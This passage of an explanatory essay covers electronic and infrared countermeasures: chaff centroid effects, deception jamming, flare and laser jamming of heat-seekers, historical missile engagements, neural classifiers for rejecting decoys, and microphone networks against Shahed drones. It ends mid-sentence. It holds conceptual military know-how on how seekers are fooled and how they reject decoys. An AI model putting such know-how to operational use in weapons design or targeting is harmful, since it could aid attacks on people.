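When a ship and a chaff cloud are in the same cell, the seeker receives one merged echo and tracks what Katsicogiannis calls the "center of gravity" of the two. Suppose the cloud is a distance d to one side of the ship, and write σ_s and σ_c for the radar cross sections of ship and chaff. On average, the aim point is displaced from the ship by

x = d × σ_c / (σ_s + σ_c)

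If a chaff cloud 100 metres from the ship returns an echo three times as strong as the ship's, x = 100 × 3 / (3 + 1) = 75 metres. The missile heads for open water, 75 metres from the middle of the ship and 25 metres from the middle of the cloud. If the echoes were equal, the missile would aim only 50 metres from the middle of the ship, and if it approached from the side it could still hit a 120-metre ship near the bow or stern.

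The ship can also improve the ratio by turning its bow or stern towards the missile, which usually weakens the ship's echo. In this example, halving σ_s moves the aim point from 75 to 86 metres, as doubling the chaff would.

The 75-metre figure is an average weighted towards strong pulses. On any single pulse, the two echoes add as waves. If they arrive exactly in step, the formula Katsicogiannis gives puts the apparent target 63 metres from the ship. If they arrive exactly out of step, it is 237 metres away, far beyond the chaff, but the echoes then largely cancel, so the pulse counts for less in the average.

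The cell narrows as the missile approaches. A 5-degree beam is 100 metres wide at a distance of about 1,150 metres, which an Exocet covers in roughly four seconds. Within that distance, the seeker can separate a ship and a chaff cloud that are 100 metres apart. But the antenna already points closer to the chaff, which also has the stronger echo, so the seeker will probably stay on the cloud. Meanwhile the ship steams away and the wind carries the chaff in another direction.

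Emsopedia's *Chaffs* calls this use "centroid mode" and distinguishes it from distraction, in which the ship fires chaff before the missile has locked on. Distraction clouds give the searching seeker other targets to find first, so they need not be in the same radar resolution cell as the ship.

### Noise, false echoes and decoys

Chaff reflects the seeker's own pulses, whereas a jammer transmits. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, separate noise jamming, which hides real echoes, from deception jamming, which adds false ones. A deception jammer receives the radar's pulse s(t), alters it and sends back a false echo:

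j(t) = A × s(t − τ) × e^(i2πFt)

The jammer sets the false echo's strength A, delay τ and frequency shift F. Each extra microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance, and the frequency shift creates a false speed. A false echo needs only enough power to cross the detection threshold, even if the real echo is stronger. The jammer transmits only part of the time, which saves power and makes the jammer harder to notice.

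The jammer can increase the delay slightly on each pulse, so that a strong false echo drifts away from the real one and draws the range gates with it. When the jammer then switches off, the gates are left at a distance where there is nothing to detect.

In the 1970s radar designers began to combine many pulses according to their exact phase, which the jammers of the time could not reproduce. Digital radio frequency memory, which appeared in the 1990s, let jammers store a digital copy of the pulse and replay it almost perfectly.

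The signals from a jammer on board a ship all come from the ship's direction. A false echo at the wrong distance may break the seeker's lock, but a missile that flies towards the source of the signals still reaches the ship. Decoys avoid this problem because they are away from the ship. They include chaff, floating metal reflectors, transmitters towed on a cable and self-propelled vehicles, such as the radar decoy drones that Russia flies at Ukraine. Calatrava and colleagues write that decoys are used to overload defences with targets, to draw a weapon away, and to provoke an enemy into switching on its radars.

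### The missile battles of 1973

*An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists combat firings from 1967 to 1992. The first ship sunk by anti-ship missiles, the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, used no countermeasures against them. Egyptian boats surprised it in 1967 with four Soviet-made Styx missiles. Three hit, and 47 of the 250 crew died.

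By October 1973 Israel had small missile boats with chaff and jammers. Their Gabriel missiles had a range of about 12 nautical miles, compared with about 25 for the enemy's Styx, so the boats had to survive a salvo before they could get close enough to fire. On 6 October, off the Syrian port of Latakia, Syrian boats launched eight Styx missiles and all missed, which Schulte attributes to chaff. The Israelis fired eleven Gabriels and scored six hits. Schulte counts 47 Styx missiles fired at Israeli vessels over the whole war, none of which hit, and 50 Gabriels, of which 19 hit enemy warships.

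Chaff may not explain all the misses. Overt Defense's *Behind a Tin Foil Shield* (2019) praises the Israeli use of chaff and jamming but calls the Styx seeker "rudimentary". The missile also had trouble with small targets. In 1970 Egypt fired four at the *Orit*, an Israeli fishing vessel about a third the size of a missile boat, and none hit it directly, although a near miss sank it. Sixteen of the 47 misses came in one battle off Baltim, Egypt, where the Egyptian boats fired from close to maximum range and fled. Schulte records only that the Israelis evaded those missiles.

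On 10 and 11 October, Syrian missile boats used merchant ships as decoys, hiding behind them and coming out only to fire. Four Gabriels hit merchant ships, including a Russian vessel that sank. No test of echo size or shape would have rejected these decoys, because they were real ships.

### The Falklands and the loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*

Chaff helps a ship only if the crew fires it in time. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft carrying Exocet missiles approached a British task force. According to *Our War*, a history on HMS Coventry's website, the destroyers *Coventry* and *Glasgow* detected signs of the attack and fired chaff. *Sheffield* did not detect the attack, and an Exocet hit the ship. The warhead failed to explode, but burning rocket fuel started fires that the crew could not control.

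On 25 May two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets at the group around the carriers *Hermes* and *Invincible*. The frigate *Ambuscade*, which lay in the missiles' path, fired distraction chaff and then more as they approached. The missiles seemed to turn slightly to their left before flying through the chaff and smoke behind the frigate. A chaff cloud has nothing solid to set off a warhead, so both missiles flew on with their seekers still searching. *Hermes* lay ahead, bow-on and trailing its own chaff, as did the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, which had no chaff launchers. The missiles hit *Atlantic Conveyor*. Twelve people died, and the fire destroyed nearly all of the ship's cargo, including helicopters that the landing force needed.

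In April 1983 a British minister told Parliament that ships had fired chaff and that the missiles failed to acquire a warship but locked on to the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, a page on *Ambuscade*'s own website, says only that the chaff "may have diverted the missile" towards the container ship.

Brooks, who was an officer on the *Atlantic Conveyor*, reconstructed the attack from ships' logs, the board of inquiry's report and letters from witnesses. Official British accounts held that the pilots had probably fired at *Ambuscade*. Brooks concludes that they aimed at *Hermes* and that *Ambuscade* happened to be in between. He agrees with the official accounts that the missiles searched for a new target after encountering the frigate's chaff.

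Brooks also found an order that earlier historians had missed. Under the agreed plan, the *Atlantic Conveyor* would turn its stern to the missiles, which meant steering 130 degrees. *Hermes* instead ordered a turn to 040 degrees, which exposed the ship's side and enlarged its radar echo. The ship was on a course of 170 degrees, and a turn *by* 40 degrees to port would have put it on 130, so Brooks suspects, plausibly, that the message was garbled. Nobody has a record of what the two missiles' seekers received, so the case that chaff sent them into the *Atlantic Conveyor* depends on the order of events and the turns that witnesses saw.

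The chaff may also have misled the British. Six Sea Dart anti-aircraft missiles from *Invincible* exploded close to *Hermes* just after the hit, and Brooks thinks *Invincible* had probably fired them at chaff from *Hermes*.

Argentina fired its last air-launched Exocet on 30 May and missed. The Royal Naval Association's *30 May* attributes the miss to chaff around the frigate *Avenger*. Schulte found that some reports credit guns and others chaff, and lists the actual defence as unknown.

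### What the hit rates show

Schulte divides the targets into three groups. Defenceless ships had no means of stopping a missile. "Defendable" ships had the means but did not use them, usually because the attack surprised them. Defended ships used guns, missiles, chaff, jamming or evasive manoeuvres. The last two rows of the table regroup Schulte's data.

| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Share that hit |
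|---|---|---|---|
| Defenceless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% |
| Defendable | 38 | 26 | 68% |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% |
| Defended, without the Styx firings of 1973 | 74 | 32 | 43% |
| Engagements that Schulte lists as successes for chaff, jamming and similar measures | 27 | 0 | 0% |

(The half hit is the near miss that sank the *Orit*.)

The fall from 68% to 26% suggests that defending a ship helps, but the 1973 war accounts for much of the difference. If the 47 Styx missiles from that war are excluded, 43% of the missiles fired at defended ships hit them. The defended group also includes ships that relied only on guns or missiles, so its hit rate doesn't isolate the effect of chaff.

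Schulte concludes that chaff, jamming and similar measures defeated every missile they were used against. That conclusion rests on 27 missiles, 23 of them Styx missiles that Syria fired within one week. Two were the Exocets of 25 May 1982, which Schulte also counts in the "defendable" group as hits on the *Atlantic Conveyor*. One was the Exocet of 30 May, for which the defence is unknown. The last was a Harpoon that an Iranian patrol boat fired at three American warships in 1988. The ships fired chaff, and the missile passed close along the side of the cruiser *Wainwright*. The data are therefore strong evidence that chaff works against a simple seeker, but much weaker evidence that it works against the missiles of the 1980s.

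Results from small boats also make chaff appear more effective than it would be for a large warship, because a boat has a weaker echo and the same cloud moves the aim point further. This matters because, according to the Navy League, Schulte's data had a lasting influence on how American analysts modelled the defence of warships in general.

False targets can also waste missiles without protecting any particular ship. In 1986 American forces fired six Harpoons at Libyan vessels, and three hit. Schulte reports that the others were probably fired at "phantom targets" the Libyans had created.

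Later engagements are harder to interpret because navies rarely publish what their decoys achieved. In October 2016 the American destroyer *Mason* fired interceptors and launched a decoy against missiles from Yemen. The missiles fell into the sea, but it was unclear from early official accounts whether any of the defences had caused this.

### Better seekers and the replies to them

A radar can separate slow-moving chaff from a fast aircraft by the Doppler shift, the same change in echo frequency that helps an active torpedo recognise a moving ship. At 10 GHz, the echo from an aircraft flying 250 metres per second faster than the chaff differs in frequency by about 17 kHz. For a ship, a speed difference of 5 metres per second produces only 330 Hz, and a ship crossing the line of sight may produce no difference, so Katsicogiannis assumed that Doppler would not help against surface targets.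 Emsopedia describes how an aircraft can counter Doppler filtering by illuminating its own chaff with a jammer, so that the signal reflected off the cloud has the frequency shift of a moving aircraft.

Narrower range gates exclude any chaff that is not at almost the same distance as the ship. A deception jammer replies by dragging the gates away. A radar with fine range resolution can also measure how much distance the target spans. DSTO's *Statistics of Radial Ship Extent as Seen by a Seeker* (2014), from an Australian defence laboratory, explains why seekers use this. Their wide beams give them little or no information about a ship's width across the line of sight, which leaves its extent in range. If a ship is roughly a rectangle of length a and width b, and θ is the angle between its axis and the line of sight, that extent is

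a cos θ + b sin θ

In a radar range profile, which plots echo strength against distance from the radar, a ship 120 metres long and 15 metres wide spans 120 metres when viewed from the bow but only 15 metres from the side. A compact decoy could match the shorter profile, and a defender can imitate the longer one by setting out several reflectors in a row. *A Novel EV-ELM-Based Recognition Method for Ship and Corner Reflector Array* (Fang, Zhang and Hua, 2025) describes such arrays as difficult to distinguish from ships in range profiles.

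Polarisation, the direction in which the radio wave's electric field oscillates, can also help distinguish a ship from chaff. Reflection can change it, and a ship's plates, masts and corners do so differently from thin chaff fibres. Defenders again respond with better reflectors. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied a many-sided reflector whose echo combines with reflections from rough water to resemble a ship's, which makes the older tests less reliable. They analyse polarisation and range together to distinguish the reflector from a ship.

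Some seekers now use Doppler beam sharpening, a simpler relative of synthetic aperture radar, to form a coarse image from Doppler differences within the beam. *Deception Jamming Against Anti-Ship Missiles Which Use Doppler Beam Sharpening Modes* (Frazer, 2020) presents two methods of inserting false targets into that image. Designers have also moved to millimetre waves, and the trade magazine *Military Technology* (2021) reports a "lively debate" about how well chaff works against them.

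A missile that homes on jamming can use a ship's own jammer to find the ship. The ship can put the jammer on a decoy some distance away, so that the missile homes on the decoy instead. But a radar whose antenna has many separate elements can combine their signals so that whatever arrives from one direction cancels out. *Experimental Characterization of a Multifunction X-Band AESA Radar Demonstrator* (2026) describes a trial at sea in which this kind of filtering suppressed a powerful jammer and recovered a vessel's echo. The filtering works when the jammer and the ship are in different directions from the radar, but if the jammer is on the ship, cancelling the jamming tends to cancel the ship's echo too.

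### Classifiers that separate ships from chaff and reflectors

Recent research replaces single tests with trained classifiers. Most of these classifiers use the range profile, a graph of echo strength against distance along the target. *Anti-Chaff Jamming Method of Radar* (2025) is unusual in using measured chaff, which the researchers released outdoors in many conditions and recorded with a radar that resolved 10 centimetres in range. They collected 12,000 chaff profiles and 12,000 "target" profiles, trained a neural network called RA-Net on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. RA-Net classified 97.10% correctly, compared with 94.35% for a simpler network.

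They then made 2,000 new recordings at other heights and distances and, for the chaff, in other winds. This modest distribution shift, which no enemy was trying to cause, lowered accuracy to 94.85%, raising the error rate from 2.9% to about 5.2%.

A larger problem is that the "targets" were corner reflectors, metal shapes that send radar energy back to its source and that navies use as decoys. The experiment shows that a network can distinguish chaff from a compact metal object, but a seeker trained on these data might reject chaff and accept a floating reflector as a target.

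*Corner Reflector Array Jamming Discrimination Using Multi-Dimensional Micro-Motion Features* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for distinguishing ships from floating reflectors. A ship is rigid, so its parts roll and pitch together, whereas reflectors in an array bob separately. The method measures these small motions and classifies the target using two hand-designed features and others extracted by a small neural network. It outperformed other methods in simulation, but real waves and reflectors that the defender has fixed to a common frame would be harder tests.

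Time is also limited. Fang and colleagues criticise existing methods for needing samples from many angles, long observation and heavy computation. A seeker that switches on 30 seconds before impact views the ship from almost the same angle throughout, and the missile must use part of that time to steer.

Noise can make a classifier misidentify ships even if it doesn't imitate a ship's radar echo. A Chinese study, *基于ARDS-Net双路径融合的实测双极化HRRP非均匀样本舰船识别方法*, tested a ship-recognition network called ARDS-Net on measured data with sea clutter and electromagnetic interference. The network identified 91.11% of ships correctly when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise (10 dB), 73.05% at 5 dB and 52.94% when the two were equal. A jammer too weak to hide a ship from detection could therefore still keep the seeker from identifying the type of ship.

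### Weapons that home on radar emissions

The Harpy loitering munition has no radar of its own and homes on radar signals that match its stored library. This gives it a large advantage in range, because those signals travel only one way to reach it. At distance R, the signal arriving at the munition is stronger than the echo arriving back at the radar by a factor of

4πR² / σ

where σ is the radar cross section of the object that returns the echo. For 2 square metres at 100 km, the factor is about 60 billion. A small, simple antenna can therefore pick up a radar from far away, even when the main beam points elsewhere.

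The surest defence against weapons that home on a radar's signal is to switch the radar off, as Serbian crews did for much of NATO's air campaign in 1999. Most of their mobile missile batteries survived, but they shot down very few aircraft. A munition can therefore succeed without hitting anything if the attacker only wants to keep the radars off. Several radars can also take turns transmitting briefly, so that the area keeps some coverage and no single radar stays on long enough to be attacked easily.

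A defender can also set up false emitters, which are transmitters that copy a radar's signals. They are much cheaper than the radar because they need relatively little power and no sensitive receiver. If a weapon relies only on its library to identify radars, a signal that matches the library entry is enough to deceive it. If a real radar and a false emitter transmit together and the seeker cannot separate them, the direction it measures can fall between the two, as it does with a ship and its chaff.

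Weapon designers have responded by adding memory and other sensors. A missile that has stored the radar's position can continue towards it after the signal stops, although a mobile radar may have moved by then. Harop, a later munition from Harpy's manufacturer, carries a camera that an operator can use to look for a radar that isn't transmitting. A camera can also show that a false emitter is only an antenna on a pole, so the defender has to make the decoy look like a radar vehicle too.

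## Heat-seeking missiles and flares

A heat-seeking missile steers by the infrared radiation from an aircraft's engine, exhaust and skin. Because it transmits nothing, it triggers no radar warning, but it also has no range gate to exclude a decoy that is nearer or further than the target. The first heat-seekers followed whatever was brightest, and a burning flare easily outshines an engine. Later seekers measured more properties of each hot object, and flare and jammer designers learned to imitate each new property or disrupt its measurement.

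### Rotating masks, flares and pulsed lamps

The American Sidewinder missile entered service in 1956. According to Air Power Australia, a defence-analysis website, an early version, the AIM-9B, had a field of view 4 degrees wide and responded only to things at least as hot as a tailpipe, so pilots had to fire it from behind the target. Its seeker could turn at no more than 11 degrees a second, so it could not follow an aircraft crossing 1 km away at 250 metres per second, which moves 14 degrees a second.

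A single heat detector registers how much radiation arrives but not where it comes from. To find the direction, designers put a rotating mask with a pattern of clear and opaque areas, called a reticle, in front of the detector. A hot spot away from the centre of the view flickers as the pattern passes over it. In simplified form, the detector's signal is

s(t) = I × [1 + k r cos(ωt − φ)]

Here, I is the brightness of the source, r its distance from the centre of the view, φ its direction, ω the rotation rate of the mask and k a constant. The strength of the flicker gives r and its timing gives φ. The seeker turns towards the source until the flicker disappears.

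When an engine and a flare are both in view, their flickers add. They cancel when the seeker points at the brightness-weighted middle of the two, much as a radar seeker settles between a ship and its chaff. If the flare is four times as bright as the engine, the seeker points 80% of the way towards the flare. The flare slows quickly in the air while the aircraft flies on, so the gap between them widens until the aircraft is out of the seeker's view. At 2 km, a 4-degree view is only 140 metres wide. The pilot can speed this up by turning sharply away from the flare, and can make the engine dimmer by reducing power. To fool this kind of seeker, a decoy only had to imitate the engine's brightness at the wavelengths the detector responded to.

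A flare works only briefly, so a helicopter that stays over a dangerous area would need a great many. From the early 1980s American helicopters carried an alternative, the ALQ-144, a hot infrared source inside a rotating shutter. Soldiers called it the "disco light". Suppose the aircraft is exactly in the centre of the seeker's view, with brightness S, and the lamp pulses in step with the mask with average brightness J. The signal is then

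s(t) = S + J + J cos(ωt − ψ)

where ψ depends on the timing of the pulses. The seeker's circuits cannot distinguish this from a steady source that lies off-centre in direction ψ, at an apparent distance of

r = (1/k) × J / (S + J)

A lamp as bright as the aircraft produces half the largest possible error, and one four times as bright produces 80% of it. The error turns the seeker away from an aircraft it had correctly centred. The lamp's designer needs to know roughly how fast the mask turns, because pulses with the wrong pattern may only make the aircraft brighter.

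### Cooled detectors and narrower views

An undated FAS briefing slide, *Advancing EO/IRCM Threat*, assigns these uncooled rotating-mask seekers to the 1960s and cooled seekers with "conical scan" to the 1970s and 1980s. Cooling and conical scan both made the missile more useful, and conical scan also made the lamp less effective.

Cooling let seekers detect longer wavelengths. Electronics For You, a trade magazine, gives a peak sensitivity of about 2 micrometres for an uncooled lead sulphide detector and 4 to 5 micrometres for an indium antimonide detector at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cooler objects emit much more of their radiation at the longer wavelengths. A seeker that detects these wavelengths can follow the exhaust plume and warm parts of the aircraft, so the missile no longer has to approach from behind.

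In the older method, the signal disappears when the target is centred. Conical scan avoids this by keeping the mask still and spinning a mirror, so the target's image circles across the mask and produces a signal even when the target is centred. The seeker measures its aiming error from how the signal's timing varies around the circle. A lamp that only changes its brightness affects this measurement less, so it must be much stronger relative to the aircraft to work.

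Neither change helps the seeker separate a flare from an engine, because it still merges everything in its field of view into one signal. The next designs, which used rosette scanning, did separate them. Air Power Australia's *Optical Warfare* lists rosette scanning as a main type of infrared tracker, alongside reticles and imaging arrays. A rosette seeker sweeps a very small field of view over the scene in a petal-shaped pattern. Each hot object produces a pulse when the field of view crosses it, and the timing of the pulse gives the object's position. Electronics For You describes fields of view about 2 milliradians wide. At 2 km this covers 4 metres, so an engine and a flare 20 metres apart appear as two objects.

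Such a seeker can also predict when the next pulse from its target should arrive and ignore everything outside that short period. This works like a radar's range gate, but selects by angle instead of range. But a flare that starts beside the engine is inside the gate at first and can draw the gate away from the target, just as a gradually delayed false echo draws away a radar's range gate.

### Colour, motion and brightness over time

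Once a seeker can separate two hot objects, it needs a rule for choosing between them. One rule compares their brightness at two wavelengths. Planck's law gives the radiation of a perfect emitter at each wavelength. For an engine part at 900 kelvins and a flare at 2,000 kelvins (illustrative temperatures), it gives these ratios:

| Source | Brightness at 2 micrometres divided by brightness at 4.5 micrometres |
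|---|---|
| Engine part, 900 K | 0.66 |
| Flare, 2,000 K | 6.4 |

The ratio for the flare is about ten times that for the engine. Size and distance change both measurements by the same factor, so they cancel. A larger or closer flare of the same kind is therefore no more convincing. (In practice the air absorbs some wavelengths more than others, and hot exhaust gas radiates mainly in narrow bands, so designers rely on measured spectra.)

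Flare makers responded with "spectral" flares, whose radiation is distributed across wavelengths more like an engine's. At 4.5 micrometres, the 2,000-kelvin source is about nine times as bright per square metre as one at 900 kelvins. A decoy that imitates the cooler source by matching its temperature therefore needs about nine times the radiating area to be as bright as the hotter one.

Later versions of the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired missile, compare infrared with ultraviolet, because a flare that matches an engine in infrared can still differ from it in ultraviolet. The US Department of Defense has said this effectively defeats modern flares, but it was assessing its own weapon.

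Seekers can also use motion to distinguish flares from aircraft. An ordinary flare has no engine, so it slows down and falls, and a seeker can reject an object that leaves the expected path too abruptly. To counter this, designers have made flares with their own thrust or a shape that keeps them moving with the aircraft for longer. The motion test is also less useful when the missile is directly behind the aircraft, because a flare that drops back along the line of sight hardly changes direction as seen from the missile.

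The third rule is to watch for sudden jumps in brightness. Because flares ignite quickly, a seeker can treat such a jump as a sign that one has appeared, then ignore new objects for a while or continue along the target's predicted path. If crews release flares before anyone fires a missile, the flares are already in the scene when the seeker locks on, and there may be no jump to detect.

### Imaging seekers and directed lasers

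An imaging seeker has an array of detectors instead of one, and measures the shape and size of each object. The AIM-9X, a current Sidewinder, has an array of 128 by 128 elements. If that array covers 3 degrees (an illustrative value), each element covers about 2 metres at 5 km, and an aircraft 15 metres long spans about seven elements. At 1 km, the aircraft spans about 37. An imaging seeker can therefore recognise an outline near the end of its flight, but at long range an aircraft and a flare are both small bright spots, and the seeker must still use colour and motion to tell them apart.

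Some newer decoys spread burning material over an area several metres across. The material can work without resembling an aircraft in detail, because it can cover part of the real aircraft in the seeker's image. The software then cannot match the full outline and has to recognise the aircraft from its nose or tail alone.

A lamp that shines in all directions works poorly against these seekers. Conical-scan seekers take a much stronger signal to deceive, and an imaging array has no rotating mask whose rhythm a lamp could copy. Engineers therefore put the energy into a narrow beam, usually from a laser. The same power in a beam 5 degrees wide is about 2,100 times as intense as it would be if spread evenly in all directions. The beam can still carry a false steering signal against a mask-based seeker, but it has to overload some of an array's detectors or hide the aircraft in glare.

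The laser fires only if a warning sensor detects the launch, usually from the rocket's heat or ultraviolet light. A turret must then track the missile accurately to keep the narrow beam on it. Each turret can jam only one missile at a time, so some aircraft carry two or more. If the beam reaches the seeker but fails to confuse it, the beam marks the aircraft's position with a bright point.

### What each added measurement costs

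The tests for flares, like a torpedo's tests for decoys, sometimes reject a real target.

| What the seeker measures | What the decoy then has to do | When a real aircraft may fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of two wavelengths | Match the colour of engine and exhaust | The pilot changes engine power, or the view shifts from tailpipe to plume |
| Motion | Keep up with the aircraft for a time | The aircraft brakes or turns sharply |
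| Brightness over time | Avoid a sudden jump | The pilot lights the afterburner |
| Shape and size | Imitate the outline or cover it | The aircraft is far away or partly hidden |

Suppose a seeker applies all four tests, each of which passes 97% of real aircraft and 30% of a mix of old flares. If the tests are independent, fewer than 1% of the flares pass all four, but 11% of the real aircraft fail at least one.

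The calculation also assumes that the flares were not designed to pass the four tests. A decoy with the right colour, a suitable path and a gradual start might regularly pass three of them, but it would be larger and more expensive than a plain flare, and an aircraft could carry fewer. Each measurement therefore excludes many cheap decoys and leaves a smaller number of expensive ones. The additional detectors, optics and processing also make every missile more expensive. An AIM-9X Block II Sidewinder cost about $381,000 in 2019.

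Old missiles remain a threat after better seekers arrive. According to the FAS slide, the worldwide threat is more than 500,000 missiles, from generations decades apart. An aircraft may therefore need plain flares against one missile and a laser against the next, and its crew often won't know which type is approaching.

### Evidence from combat and tests

Widely repeated figures for aircraft losses to heat-seeking missiles often have no traceable source. One popular claim is that these missiles caused about 80% of air losses in the 1991 Gulf War. Another version limits the 80% to American fixed-wing aircraft and to missiles fired from the ground. *Simulation Analysis on the Characteristics of Aerosol Particles to Inhibit the Infrared*, a study of ways to hide exhaust heat, puts the share at 70–80% of damaged aircraft in "recent local wars" but does not name the wars. A fourth claim is that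 heat-seeking missiles caused 90% of American air combat losses between 1984 and 2009. The figures are similar, but they do not confirm one another because they cover different aircraft, periods and kinds of attack.

Even an accurate figure for the share of aircraft losses caused by heat-seeking missiles would be little help in judging how well flares work, because it excludes missiles that missed. If heat-seekers brought down ten aircraft, the share would be the same whether their users fired 12 missiles or 200. Schulte's data on anti-ship missiles do include misses.

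If a missile misses an aircraft that has released flares, it might have missed anyway, so the miss doesn't prove that the flares worked. In 2002, attackers fired shoulder-launched missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya. The missiles missed, although there is no firm evidence that the airliner released flares.

Combat losses are similarly weak evidence of how well infrared jamming lamps work. According to an account credited to the historian Alfred Price, the only American Apache helicopter lost to a heat-seeking missile in the 1991 war still had the old ALQ-144 lamp. The army had fitted an improved model to two-thirds of the Apaches in the region. Even if the new lamp made no difference, there was a one-in-three chance that a single loss would be a helicopter without it.

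Controlled tests avoid some of these difficulties. FTD (1974), a report for the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, covers airborne trials of a standard American flare against American Falcon and Soviet Atoll missiles. It discusses the flare's effectiveness only in relation to the test conditions, which matter because engine power and viewing angle can change the contrast between aircraft and flare.

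The choice of flare can matter as much. The AIM-9P, another Sidewinder, reportedly ignored American flares in tests but followed Soviet ones, which had "different burn time, intensity and separation". This is a clear example of distribution shift, because the designers had American flares to work with and the missile's rejection rules fitted those too closely.

Some commentators suspect that the same thing happened on 18 June 2017, when an American pilot fired an AIM-9X at a Syrian Su-22 and the missile failed to follow it. The pilot then shot the aircraft down with a radar-guided missile. The AIM-9P tests make this theory plausible, but a fault in the missile could also explain a single miss, and no public seeker data settle the question.

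### Networks trained to reject flares

With an imaging seeker, rejecting flares becomes an image-recognition problem. Chinese universities and missile institutes publish much of the open research on it. Three studies from 2026 use trained networks in different ways, and all rely on simulation.

*Dual-IRDet* (Luo, Ruan and Li, 2026) gives a neural network a medium-wave and a long-wave infrared image of the same scene. Separate branches extract features from each image, and another module learns how the two sets of features relate. Like the two-wavelength test, the network compares two bands, but it learns the comparison through training and can compare whole regions of the image. On simulated images with decoys, its average recognition accuracy was 81.8%, 3.3% higher than that of YOLOv7, a general-purpose object detector.

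Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Dual-Branch Anti-Jamming Recognition Model Based on Spatial-Temporal-Spectral Features*, found that aircraft and decoy differ greatly in colour when the missile's seeker views the aircraft at a wide angle from its tail, but only slightly when the seeker is almost directly behind. Their model therefore has two branches. The first follows the spectrum over a sequence of images and handles wide angles. The second combines motion, brightness and ratios between wavelength bands and handles narrow angles. On simulated experimental data and synthetic data, accuracy exceeded 90% at long range, where the target is only a small spot.

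Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Research on infrared target detection algorithm based on traditional and intelligent fusion*, keep the hand-written rules and add a network. Their institute, the China Airborne Missile Academy, develops air-to-air missiles. The system weights the outputs of both by confidence and combines them at several stages of processing. In a simulation with 3,072 image sequences, the combination raised the probability of successful detection by 12.99% over the rules alone. Engineers can still inspect the rules to help explain some of the system's errors.

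These accuracies cannot be ranked against each other because each study uses its own data and measure of success. The abstracts also do not report accuracy on the same scenes without decoys, which would help show how many errors the flares caused. At an accuracy of 81.8%, some of the errors might come from dim aircraft or cluttered backgrounds rather than flares. The abstracts also omit accuracy on a type of decoy absent from the network's training data.

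Most of the real infrared images available have contained no real flares. In *Infrared Aircraft Detection Algorithm Based on High-Resolution Feature-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Network*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2024) took 22,043 infrared images of helicopters from a public collection and drew decoys onto them with software. Each decoy was a round spot, brightest in the middle, that grew, shrank and gradually moved away from the helicopter. The network labelled every pixel as head, tail, propeller, decoy or background, so that it could still find a helicopter when only one part was visible.

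The network scored 92.74%, measured as the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the categories. Most of its advantage over the basic design came from adding a training term that rewards overlap with the true area. The researchers added it because a network that labels everything as background gets 99% of the pixels right if a helicopter covers 1% of the image.

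The researchers divided the images into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1. All the decoys followed the same three drawing rules, so the test measured how well the network recognised decoys of the kind it was trained on. Real flares can have smoke, irregular flames and trails, and several flares can merge. If the researchers assigned images to these sets individually, the test images may closely resemble neighbouring frames in the training set.

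Earlier work had a similar gap. In *Anti-Interference Aircraft-Tracking Method in Infrared Imagery*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested their tracker on real sequences without decoys and on simulated images, but not against real flares.

A missile can correct some recognition errors by comparing the many images it receives during flight, but a flare that resembles the aircraft in one image will probably still resemble it in the next. *Anti-interference recognition method of aerial infrared target* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that used links between successive images and reached 94% accuracy with decoys present, 3% above a method that did not use these links. If a classifier is right on 91% of single images and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five images is right more than 99% of the time. The modest gain in the study therefore suggests that the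 errors were far from independent.

*A study on IR target recognition approach in aerial jamming environment* describes accounting for every possible jamming condition as very difficult, and instead generates a large set of simulated examples and estimates probabilities from them. These examples can cover many arrangements of known decoys, but they can't supply the burn time or colour of an enemy flare that nobody has measured, which was the problem with the AIM-9P. A more informative experiment would leave one type of flare out of training entirely and report accuracy on that type separately.

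Aircraft can use trained software too. *Intelligent decision-making of airborne terminal infrared composite jamming based on DACTM-PPO* (2026) describes a program that decides when to use flares and a directed laser together. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving scores that rewarded effective jamming and penalised wasted or excessive use. In simulated engagements, aircraft using it survived more often and used their resources more efficiently than aircraft following preset rules. But the program learned against the simulator's missile models, so it too would face a distribution shift if it met a seeker with different rejection rules.

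## Drone raids on Ukraine: microphone networks and radar decoys

Since September 2022 Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities and power stations with the Shahed-136, an Iranian propeller-driven drone that explodes on its target, and with the Geran-2, a Russian-built version. Terzi and Khomovska, of the Snake Island Institute in Ukraine, estimate that Russia had launched more than 73,870 drones of this type by early 2026. In this case the defender operates the sensors and the attacker uses decoys.

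Ukraine's defenders have to find drones that fly too low for most radars, and then work out which carry explosives. Ukraine used thousands of microphones to find the drones. Russia made the armed ones harder to identify by adding unarmed drones with an enlarged radar echo to its raids.

### Why radar misses low drones

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a low drone stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. Over flat ground, a radar antenna h₁ metres high can detect a drone h₂ metres high out to roughly

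distance in km = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A drone flying at 2,000 metres comes into view of a radar antenna 10 metres above the ground at about 196 km, but a drone at 50 metres does so only at 42 km. A Geran-2 at its top speed of 185 km/h covers those 42 km in under 14 minutes. Hills and buildings shorten the radar's line of sight further. *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) adds that small drones return weak echoes because of their size and materials. More radars would close the gaps, but they are expensive, and their transmissions reveal their positions.

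### How the microphone networks locate a drone

A Shahed drone is loud, and microphones can pick it up without transmitting anything an enemy could detect. Petrov's *Ukraine conflict* reports on a conference where the Ukrainian organisation Skyfortress described its sensors. Each was a box of about 30 by 30 by 5 centimetres containing an ordinary Android smartphone, which recorded continuously and sent its data over the mobile network. Skyfortress began installing them in the winter of 2022 and connected them to Virazh, Ukraine's air-defence command network. Later versions have their own processors and sound cards.

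As with ships, software can look for the regular sound of the propeller blades. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, gives its lowest tone as

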